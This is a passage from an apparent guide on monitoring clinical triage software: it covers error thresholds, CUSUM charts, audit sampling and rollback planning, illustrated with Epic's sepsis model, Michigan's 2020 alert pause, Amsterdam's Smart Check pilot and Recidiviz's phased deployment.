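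Before switching to the new version, the clinic should run it and the old one on checked messages that it hasn't used for training. It should adopt the new version only if the total harm from misses and false alarms falls, whether or not staff override it less often.

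## Setting error thresholds that trigger action

After checking a month's messages, the clinic knows how many errors its software makes, but it must still decide how many are too many. An error threshold is a level of measured error, set in advance, at which a named person must take a specified action. If the clinic waits for bad figures before choosing the level, somebody can always argue for collecting another month of data before acting.

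To set its thresholds, the clinic chooses the errors that matter, measures how well it sorted messages before it had the software, and decides how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. It then sets a warning level and a stop level, and names who acts at each.

### Choosing the errors

An error rate depends on how the hospital defines a case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Mass General Brigham of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, and clinicians weren't shown its scores. The 198,494 hospital visits included 5,832 cases of sepsis by one standard definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by a third. A hospital that hadn't fixed its definition in advance could change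 its miss rate just by switching definitions.

The hospital must also decide whether to count patients or alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 227,091 visits in four American health systems. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But when the researchers counted every alert, and treated it as correct only if sepsis began within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist, and the per-alert figure suits one that pages a doctor for every alert.

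*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* suggests that the lowest under-triage rate it found, 2%, may reflect a stricter definition that counts only harmful cases. The clinic will count a miss whenever the software fails to flag a message from a patient who needed a clinician the same day. It will judge that need by the patient's condition when the message arrived, and report misses as a share of urgent messages.

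### What hospitals found when they tested Epic's model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers compared its scores with their own patients' outcomes. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Michigan's hospital had paused these alerts for a time in 2020, for a different reason.

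These counts also give the share of alerts that were right. The model caught 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases, so its precision was

843 / 6,971 = 0.12

The other 6,128 alerts were false, and doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The journal first printed this figure as 15 and corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). A hospital that plans to base a threshold on a published figure like this should first check it by dividing the total number of alerts by the number of true ones.

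The alerts were less useful than the 12% figure suggests, because most of the 843 patients received antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged only 183 who did not, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic, the model's developer, reported figures of 77% to 83%, compared with 63% at Michigan, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. NHLBI, the American heart and lung institute that supported the research, describes the Michigan result as "63% effective", but the figure is an AUC of 0.63, not a share of cases. At the cut-off in use, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which in his view made it imprecise and not meaningful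 to patients or hospitals.

The first version's accuracy also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill.

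In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital group can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues found that it performed better than the first version in all four health systems. At 60% sensitivity, the first version's precision was only 7% to 14%.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% |
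| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The researchers' 60% figure for Michigan excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on a score from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to about 42%.

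At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 caught 82.4% of sepsis cases by the definition used to train the model. It flagged 21.2% of visits, and 11.4% of those flagged were sepsis cases. Precision was about the same as the first version's at Michigan, with far fewer misses, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Newer versions have improved, but false alarms still greatly outnumber real cases, and a hospital cannot infer its own error rates from another's results.

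### Measuring the process before the system

Whether a 10% miss rate is bad depends on how many cases staff missed without the software. In a study by Sax and colleagues, Californian nurses under-triaged more than a third of patients with one of three dangerous conditions, so a tool that missed a fifth of such patients might still be an improvement.

In a study of AI-supported triage covering 174,648 visits to three emergency departments, one measure of error improved after the tool was introduced and another did not. A department can't judge whether a mixed result like this is good until it has decided how much each type of error matters.

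Suppose that before the clinic had its software, nurses skimmed all 10,000 messages for 90 seconds each. A check of those months shows that they missed 60 of 400 urgent messages and gave priority to 300 that didn't need it. The software, before anyone corrects it, misses 40 and raises 440 false alarms. It avoids 20 misses but adds 140 false alarms, so it is better than the old process only if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm.

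The clinic should take its baseline from several ordinary months. If it used only the weeks of a flu outbreak, when tired nurses made more mistakes than usual, almost any software would look like an improvement.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The same weighing determines where the cut-off for a flag should be, by the formula that earlier gave a nurse's limit for leaving a message in the routine queue. Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, *C*_FA the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of a miss. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FA with a flag and *p* × *C*_miss without one, so the software should flag the message when

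(1 − *p*) × *C*_FA < *p* × *C*_miss, which means *p* > *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With the clinic's earlier ratio of 19, it is 5%.

Nobody can measure this ratio exactly, but the clinic could ask its nurses how many patients they would ring needlessly to find one more urgent case. If the answers range from 10 to 50, the cut-off could be anywhere from 9% to 2%. The clinic should then check how many messages fall between those limits. If there are few, the disagreement hardly matters. It should also ask again when staffing changes, because a false alarm does little harm on a quiet day but delays help for somebody who is ill on a busy one.

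The formula gives a probability, but many systems' scores aren't probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that an Epic score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital therefore has to group past cases by score, calculate the share of each group that was real, and set the cut-off where that share falls to the formula's probability. The precision of all flags together is the wrong guide, because lowering the cut-off would add only the cases that scored just below it.

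Whether a model is worth using also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. Dutta and colleagues calculated one model's net benefit, which counts the cases it catches and subtracts false alarms, weighted by their relative harm. The model was beneficial only at low cut-off probabilities, which apply when a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss. It might therefore be worth using in a hospital where an alert sends a nurse to check the patient, but perhaps not in one where an alert leads to strong antibiotics.

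### Warning and stop levels

The clinic can derive its stop level from the baseline. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the old process cost 60 × 19 + 300 = 1,440 a month, measured in false alarms. The software costs 1,200. With 440 false alarms, its cost would reach 1,440 at

(1,440 − 440) / 19 = 52.6 misses

If the software misses 53 of 400 urgent messages, the clinic would have done better with its old process. The stop level is therefore a miss rate of about 13% of urgent messages. Staff corrections provide some further protection, but the clinic shouldn't count them here because they could hide that the software is getting worse.

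The warning level should leave time to find the cause, so it could be set at 11.5%, halfway between the usual rate of 10% and the stop level of 13%. In a single month with 400 urgent messages, chance could easily push a steady 10% rate to 11.5% or even 13%. Over three months and 1,200 urgent messages, the usual variation is only about 0.9 percentage points either way, so a steady system would reach the warning level about once in 20 quarters and hardly ever reach the stop level. The clinic should therefore apply both levels to three months of data, but act at once on a sudden collapse or a death.

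If false alarms rise, the number of misses that triggers a stop has to fall. With 630 false alarms, the software would need only 43 misses to cost as much as the old process.

### Auditing the unflagged messages

Staff read most of the unflagged messages and report the misses they notice, which gives the clinic a running count. The count is incomplete because staff overlook some misses and nobody reads the appointment messages that the software closes. The clinic therefore needs to audit a random sample that includes messages nobody has opened.

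Suppose a clinician checks 600 of the month's 9,200 unflagged messages and finds no urgent ones. The miss rate among unflagged messages might still be above zero. If it were *m*, the chance of finding nothing in 600 would be (1 − *m*)⁶⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%

The audit shows only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. At 0.5%, the software would miss 46 of 9,200 messages. Since it flagged 360 urgent messages, it would be missing 11% of all urgent messages. The clinic's software misses 40 a month, and an audit of 600 messages would find none of them about one time in 15.

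The clinic can learn more from the same 600 checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, just below the cut-off of 0.15. Each miss found must then count for the number of messages it represents. The third column gives the true numbers, which the clinic would not know, to show how well the method works.

| Score | Unflagged messages | True misses | Checked | Each checked message represents | Misses found |
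|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 300 | 16 | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.03 to 0.09 | 1,900 | 14 | 200 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Below 0.03 | 7,000 | 10 | 300 | 23.3 | 1 |

The estimate is 5 × 3 + 1 × 9.5 + 1 × 23.3, or about 48 misses. Without the weights, it would be 7/600 × 9,200, or about 107.

The gain in precision is modest, with the typical error of the estimate falling from about 24 misses with a plain random sample to about 19. The single miss found in the lowest band accounts for almost half of the estimated total, so finding one more or one fewer there would change the estimate considerably. The larger benefit is that the clinician can expect to find about seven misses to learn from instead of two or three. Checking only messages near the cut-off would miss the software's most confident mistakes, which are in the lowest band.

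An audit of this size can't distinguish 40 misses from 53, so it can't test the stop level by itself, but it can reveal a large rise in misses. If the software began to miss 200 urgent messages a month, a simple random sample of 600 would contain about 13 of them. The audit also shows whether staff are overlooking many of the misses they are supposed to report. The checks take 30 hours, which the clinic's staff don't have, so the clinic would need to hire a temporary nurse for about four days each quarter.

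### Checking every week without crying wolf

A manager who tests the error rate every week will eventually see an alarming result by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alert and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

Even monthly tests would give a 46% chance of at least one false alert in a year. Staff who have investigated several false alerts may not take the next one seriously. The manager could lower the weekly significance threshold from 5% to about 0.1%, but the clinic would then miss a slow decline in which no single week looks unusual.

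A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for slow declines. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for factory production. Instead of judging each week separately, it adds up the amounts by which results exceed what is normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies it to medical AI. For increases, the formula is

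*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's result, *μ*₀ is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S* starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later problem. When *S* exceeds a limit *h*, somebody investigates.

Clinic staff normally find about eight misses a week among the symptom and medicine messages. The standard deviation of such counts is roughly the square root of their average, or about 2.8 here. The clinic sets *k* at half the standard deviation, 1.4, and *h* at five times the standard deviation, 14. Each week it adds the number of misses above 9.4 (the usual eight plus *k*) to a running total.

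| Week | Misses found | Misses minus 9.4 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 13 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.6 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 11 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.6 | 15.2 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 10. Seven weeks in a row were above average, although no single week came near 16.5, the threshold under a common three-standard-deviation rule.

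The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 checks between false alarms for these settings, or almost nine years of weekly checks. That figure assumes that results follow a bell curve around a known average, but small counts follow a bell curve only roughly. The clinic can simulate its own chart to find a suitable limit, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends.

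A higher limit means fewer false alarms but later detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested this trade-off in 48 simulated runs of clinical risk models, each with a fault introduced partway through. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. Detected faults fell only from 41 to 38, but the average delay in detecting them rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. A clinic that can't spare staff for investigations might accept that delay, though the results come from one kind of simulated fault.

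A count of misses can rise during an outbreak even though the software is no worse, because if twice as many patients are urgently ill, it will miss about twice as many. Surgeons' results raise a similar problem, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version of the running total for yes-or-no outcomes that the clinic can adapt. To tell a 10% miss rate from a 15% one, the clinic would add ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41 to the total for each urgent message the software missed and subtract 0.06 for each one it caught. About seven catches cancel one miss, so the total tends to rise only if the software misses more than about one urgent message in eight. This version needs its own limit.

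An alarm means only that something has probably changed; for example, the nurses may have started reading more carefully and found misses they used to overlook. The clinic should therefore treat the chart as a warning and base the decision to stop on the quarterly miss rate. It should also show managers the plain weekly counts, because *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found CUSUM charts harder to interpret than simpler ones.

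Performance may stay within the control limits for a long time. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a year of checks on a hospital's blood-culture tool during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tool had not been trained on COVID-19 patients, but none of its three performance measures crossed a control limit.

### Late outcomes and treatment that hides errors

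Some errors become apparent long after the software makes them. Allegheny County's model predicts what will happen within two years, so a threshold based on that outcome would trigger action two years after screeners saw the scores.

Late reports can also make recent months look better than they were. Suppose hospitals report half of the clinic's serious misses within a month and the rest within six months. In December, the clinic will know about nearly all of June's misses but only half of November's. It should compare the misses reported within the same interval for each month, such as 30 days. A second clinician's judgement is available within days, so it can trigger action early, and the later hospital reports can show whether it was reliable.

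Successful treatment causes a different problem by making correct flags look wrong, which is related to the selective labels that complicate the study of overrides. Suppose the clinic scores its software by whether patients end up in hospital, and all 400 urgent patients would end up there without prompt care. The software flags 360 of them, and prompt care keeps 180 of those at home. Those 180 flags will look like false alarms.

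| | True figure | Figure based on hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 360 of 800 (45%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) |
| Urgent messages missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 220 (18%) |
| Unflagged messages that were urgent | 40 of 9,200 (0.4%) | 40 of 9,200 (0.4%) |

At 18%, the clinic would stop a system because it had helped 180 patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found the same effect in simulations. When a model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its measured precision by about 65%, although the model hadn't changed.

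They also show that the error rate among unflagged cases isn't distorted if the model influences care only through its alerts, which is a good reason to audit unflagged messages. But this condition may not hold in practice, because a nurse might relax when she sees that a message has no flag. If care then gets slower, the software will have worsened outcomes in the group meant to provide an undistorted measure.

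One remedy is to hide the software's output for a random share of patients, but this becomes ethically difficult once staff depend on the software. Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that estimates how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented. It works in their simulations, but it requires knowing every important factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and nobody can verify that none is missing. For a small clinic, it is simpler to have a clinician judge each sampled message by the patient's condition on arrival.

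Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having suspected infection only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A false alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore become more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

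### Thresholds for groups of patients

A model can have an acceptable overall error rate but a poor one in the group that matters most. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 cases. The overall figure was higher partly because two-thirds of all visits were by people sent home from the emergency department, who very rarely had sepsis. The best-balanced cut-off for the admitted patients was 18 instead of 9, and at 18 the model would still have flagged more than a third of them.

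Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate. Another hospital would have to check whether this holds for its own patients.

Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 400 urgent messages each month come from patients writing in a second language. The software misses four of these (20%) and 36 of the other 380 (9.5%). The overall miss rate is still 10%, so no threshold is crossed. The clinic therefore needs a separate limit for second-language writers.

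One month of data is too little to apply that limit. If the group's true miss rate were 10%, four or more misses in 20 messages would still occur by chance in about one month in eight. The same pattern over six months, 24 misses in 120, would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The clinic can shorten the wait by including more of these messages in its audit and weighting the results, as it does for messages near the cut-off.

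If the group reaches its limit, the clinic can lower the cut-off for these patients' messages while it looks for the cause. The cost formula still requires a flag at a 5% chance of being urgent, but a model that underrates these patients may score them 0.08 when other patients with the same risk get 0.15. A nurse could also read all of these messages first, which would be practical for a small group.

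### Recidiviz's stage-by-stage limits

Most organisations don't publish their thresholds. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes part of the system at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for American prisons, probation and parole. Its Meetings tool transcribes and summarises conversations between officers and the people they supervise. A wrong summary can affect somebody's liberty, although the tool doesn't do triage.

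Reviewers grade each output by its possible consequences. A "BAD" output could lead to the wrong official response, for instance by recording that someone uses drugs when he said he doesn't. A "PARTIAL" output has a significant mistake that causes inconvenience, such as giving a task to the wrong person, and a "GOOD" output is broadly accurate. The BAD and PARTIAL rates must each be below a limit before the tool moves to the next phase, and the limits get stricter with each phase. If errors rise and stay high, the tool goes back a phase.

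| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Most meetings a week | Outputs that people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1 or 2 | 20 | All, within two business days |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | 50 | All, alongside an AI reviewer |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including everything flagged |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample, while the AI reviewer checks all |

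Separate limits for BAD and PARTIAL outputs prevent many trivial successes from offsetting a dangerous error. The cap on meetings limits the harm while reviewers are learning how the tool fails. But the caps make rare errors slow to measure. By the same arithmetic as the clinic's audit, reviewers need about 300 outputs without a BAD one to show that the BAD rate is probably below 1%. That would take 15 weeks in phase 1 or six in phase 2.

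In phase 3, people review at most about 20 outputs a week, no more than in phase 1, although there are ten times as many meetings. Those 20 include every flagged output, so they aren't a random sample, and their raw error rate would overstate the true one. The AI reviewer learned from human reviewers and may miss the same errors they do. After full release, Recidiviz's staff therefore still read some of the outputs it rated GOOD, which serves the same purpose as auditing unflagged messages.

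Recidiviz hasn't published its limits, so outsiders can't judge whether they are strict enough. In its account, Inagaki also writes that overall improvement doesn't justify worse outcomes for any individual, a principle that conflicts with weighing harms against benefits. Triage can't fully meet that standard, because moving one patient forward in a queue moves another back. The clinic's software might catch 20 more urgent messages than the old process and still miss one that a nurse would have noticed. The principle is more useful as a reason to investigate every serious miss, even when the overall rate is well within its limit.

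### Who acts at each level

The clinic can now write its thresholds down, with a person and a deadline for each.

| Measure | Warning level and action | Stop level and action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of urgent messages missed, over three months | 11.5%: the clinical lead orders an extra audit within a week | 13%: the lead withdraws the software's flags the same day |
| CUSUM of weekly misses | Above 14: the lead looks for a cause within two working days | None |
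| Urgent messages that the software closed unread | One: a nurse reads similar closed messages the same day | Five in a month: the duty nurse turns off automatic closing |
| Share of urgent second-language messages missed, over six months | 15%: the lead adds these messages to the next audit | 20%: a nurse reads all of them first until the fault is fixed |
| Symptom messages still unread at the end of the day | Any: the duty nurse tells the practice manager | Two days in a row: the manager moves staff from other work |

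Five urgent messages among 3,990 would exceed the limit of one in 1,000 that the clinic set before it allowed automatic closing. The last row measures staffing instead of software, but the software can safely order the symptom queue only if nurses reach the end of it.

The lead needs a deputy with the same powers, since errors can occur while she is away. Neither should need permission to act from the manager who bought the software. They can act without waiting for proof of the cause, because the clinic can restore the software if the alarm turns out to be false.

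The clinic also needs a rule for missing data. If staff don't complete an audit or update the chart on time, the lead should treat that measure as having reached its warning level. Otherwise, the clinic could stay below a threshold simply by not measuring.

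## Planning and carrying out a rollback

When an error rate reaches its stop level, the clinical lead still has to decide what to withdraw. A rollback can cover one type of message, one action the software is allowed to take, or one version of the software. She could also turn the software off and have nurses sort every message by hand, but that takes the most staff time and often goes further than the fault requires.

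### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Option | Fault it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off | Urgent cases score just below it | More false alarms |
| Raise the cut-off | Staff can't keep up with the flags | More missed cases |
| Remove a case type | Errors are confined to that type | Staff must sort those cases themselves |
| Let the software advise but not act | It closes or routes cases wrongly, and a reader would notice | Somebody needs time to read them |
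| Restore an earlier version | Errors began with an update | The old version may be unavailable or out of date |
| Use simple rules | The model is unpredictable, but staff can list the main danger signs | Rules miss unusual wording |
| Work by hand | Nobody knows the cause, or the records feeding the software are wrong | Needs the most staff |

Changing the cut-off works only if the software still ranks cases well. If urgent messages now turn up at every score, no cut-off will separate them from the rest. The lead can check this quickly by looking at the scores of the last 50 messages that staff confirmed as urgent.

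Stopping the software from acting on its own is usually the fastest remedy for wrong closures, because it can keep sorting while people make the final decision. This helps less when its advice is misleading. If staff have started to trust a faulty "routine" label, the clinic should hide the label too.

Simple rules are cruder than a model, but staff can tell which messages the rules will miss. A rule that moves messages containing "chest pain" or "can't breathe" to the front of the queue won't catch "winded on the stairs since Sunday", and a nurse who knows this can watch for such messages.

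If the cause is unknown, the lead should first choose an option that would protect patients from the worst plausible fault. She can restore some of the software's functions once she knows more.

### When the earlier version is gone

Restoring an earlier version works well after a bad update but poorly when the patients have changed, because the earlier version was trained on even older records. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates this with a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its results from 2008 to 2010 suggest.

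The clinic also has to restore everything that changed with the model, including the cut-off, rules, prompt and data feed. Software that learns from staff may store their corrections separately from the model, as Kiro's agent does. If those corrections caused the fault, the old model will repeat the fault until someone removes them.

A supplier may have withdrawn the version the clinic wants to restore. Companies that host language models retire old ones, and customers usually can't keep a copy. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The clinic measures its miss rate over three months, so a version could be retired before the clinic had enough data to decide to roll back to it.

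Retirement terms differ between suppliers and change often, so the lead should check the retirement dates every quarter, for both the version in use and the one she would restore. The clinic could ask for a contract that keeps the previous version available for six months after each update. If the supplier refuses, the plan should rely on simple rules or manual work instead.

### Decisions that a rollback doesn't undo

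Rolling back the software affects only new messages, so messages it wrongly closed before the rollback stay closed. The patients who sent them may still be waiting for an answer.

Suppose the clinic restores an earlier version three weeks after a bad update. In that time, the faulty version closed about 2,750 appointment messages that nobody read. The clinic can list them from its log and run the saved inputs through the restored version. If that version flags 50, a nurse should read those first, which would take two and a half hours. She should start with the newest, because those patients are the most likely to still be waiting for help that could make a difference.

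This comparison can't find urgent messages that both versions miss. A nurse could carefully read a random 300 of the remaining 2,700 in 15 hours, but even if none of the 300 were urgent, as many as 27 of the 2,700 (1%) might be. Skimming all 2,700 for 30 seconds each would take 22.5 hours and give every patient a chance of being noticed. The skim is better here because the aim is to find particular patients rather than to estimate an error rate.

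The clinic should also recheck messages that staff left in the routine queue while the faulty version was running, since staff may have assumed that messages without a flag were not urgent. A rollback cannot undo delays that have already happened, and if a patient came to harm, the clinic has to tell her.

### Michigan's pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, said nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable" (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

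Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared a week shortly before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

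The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the figures show a heavier workload but not whether the model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, but that can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer there would have had an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have had 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came either from sicker, newly admitted patients or from a model that now gave higher scores to similar patients. Alerts for sicker patients might well have been correct.

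Even a correct sepsis alert could have been of little use. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infections, a response that may not suit patients with COVID-19.

Their weekly figures make it possible to test what a limit set in advance would have done.

| Start of week | Patients with an alert | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
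| From 56 days before the first case to the day of the case | 9% to 10% | 863 to 983 |
| 7 days after | 11% | 911 |
| 14 days after | 15% | 1,042 |
| 21 days after | 21% | 1,363 |
| 28 days after | 23% | 1,478 |

An alert limit of 12% of patients would have raised no false alarms in the earlier weeks. The hospitals as a group would have crossed it in the week that began 14 days after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so the limit might have given about a week's warning. A limit of 1,200 alerts a day would have given hardly any warning, because the falling number of patients held the total down at first. Both limits were chosen with hindsight using averages across the hospitals, and Michigan's own figures may have followed a different pattern.

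Crossing such a limit should trigger an accuracy check. At Michigan's earlier precision of 12%, about 24 of 200 recent alerts would be correct. If reviewers found 12 or fewer correct alerts, the model would probably have deteriorated, and turning it off would make sense. If they found 24 or more, the hospital could raise the cut-off until nurses could keep up with the alerts.

A hospital filling with COVID-19 patients might not have had anyone free to review 200 charts. Michigan also risked missing few useful warnings by pausing the alerts if, as before the pandemic, only about one alert in 38 was for a sepsis patient who wasn't getting antibiotics in time.

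### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Michigan's nurses wanted relief from a tool already in use, while Amsterdam had to decide whether to continue a pilot that had disappointed its developers.

Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. It also wanted wrong flags to fall equally on different groups.

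According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the first version of the city's model wrongly flagged men and people with a migration background too often. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, and most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared in tests.

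The city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city supplied. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals, a reversal of the bias found in the first tests.

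Accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model's screening with the caseworkers'. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation. That check may be the human review Pulitzer Center means, but it wouldn't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

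Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Earlier in November, an adviser had recommended ending the project. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, his two main reasons were that the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown enough need for it to justify that risk. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing.

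The city had reasons to keep testing. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have reduced flags by raising it. The difference between men and women is also less certain than it looks. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the difference would be 22%, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The reversal of the nationality bias was harder to explain, however, and more testing would have exposed more applicants to investigations, which can delay payments and involve unannounced home visits. The model had also failed to find problems more efficiently, so the city had little benefit to weigh against those harms.

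The weak point of Amsterdam's rollback was the return to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the Smart Check pilot. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias. Stopping Smart Check may have been right, but it didn't make the screening fair, and the city needed to test the caseworkers as strictly as it had tested the model.

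### How many people the fallback needs

If a clinic's nurses read only the 800 messages flagged each month, withdrawing the software would give them another 9,200 to read. At three minutes each, these would take 460 hours, the work of about three full-time staff.

The clinic in this example is in a better position because its staff already read every message about symptoms and medicines. Its fallback depends on how much of the software it has to withdraw.

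| Fallback | What staff read | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything carefully | 10,000 messages at 3 minutes | 500 |
| Return to the old process | 10,000 messages at 90 seconds | 250 |
| Withdraw all flags but keep the four message types | 4,500 symptom and medicine messages at 3 minutes, and 4,000 appointment messages at 30 seconds | 258 |
| Turn off automatic closing only | The usual 4,560 messages at 3 minutes, and 3,990 appointment messages at 30 seconds | 261 |

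In the last two rows, clinicians continue to read routine questions about test results. The third row works only if the clinic can still separate the message types without the faulty software, for instance by having patients choose from a menu. It needs eight hours more than the 250 available, which one extra shift could cover. Returning to the old process fits the hours exactly, but it used to miss 60 urgent messages a month.

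The clinic has only half the hours it would need to read every message carefully, so it should arrange temporary nurses in advance and decide which other work can wait. It can also put a notice on the message form that patients with dangerous symptoms should call, although some patients won't read it.

These reserves can become harder to keep as the software works better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in which AI support reduced the work of reading X-rays by 44%. If a screening service cut its reading staff by the same proportion and then had to withdraw the AI, the remaining staff would have 79% more work. A manager calculating the saving should therefore subtract the cost of keeping enough staff for the fallback.

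### Whether staff can still do the work

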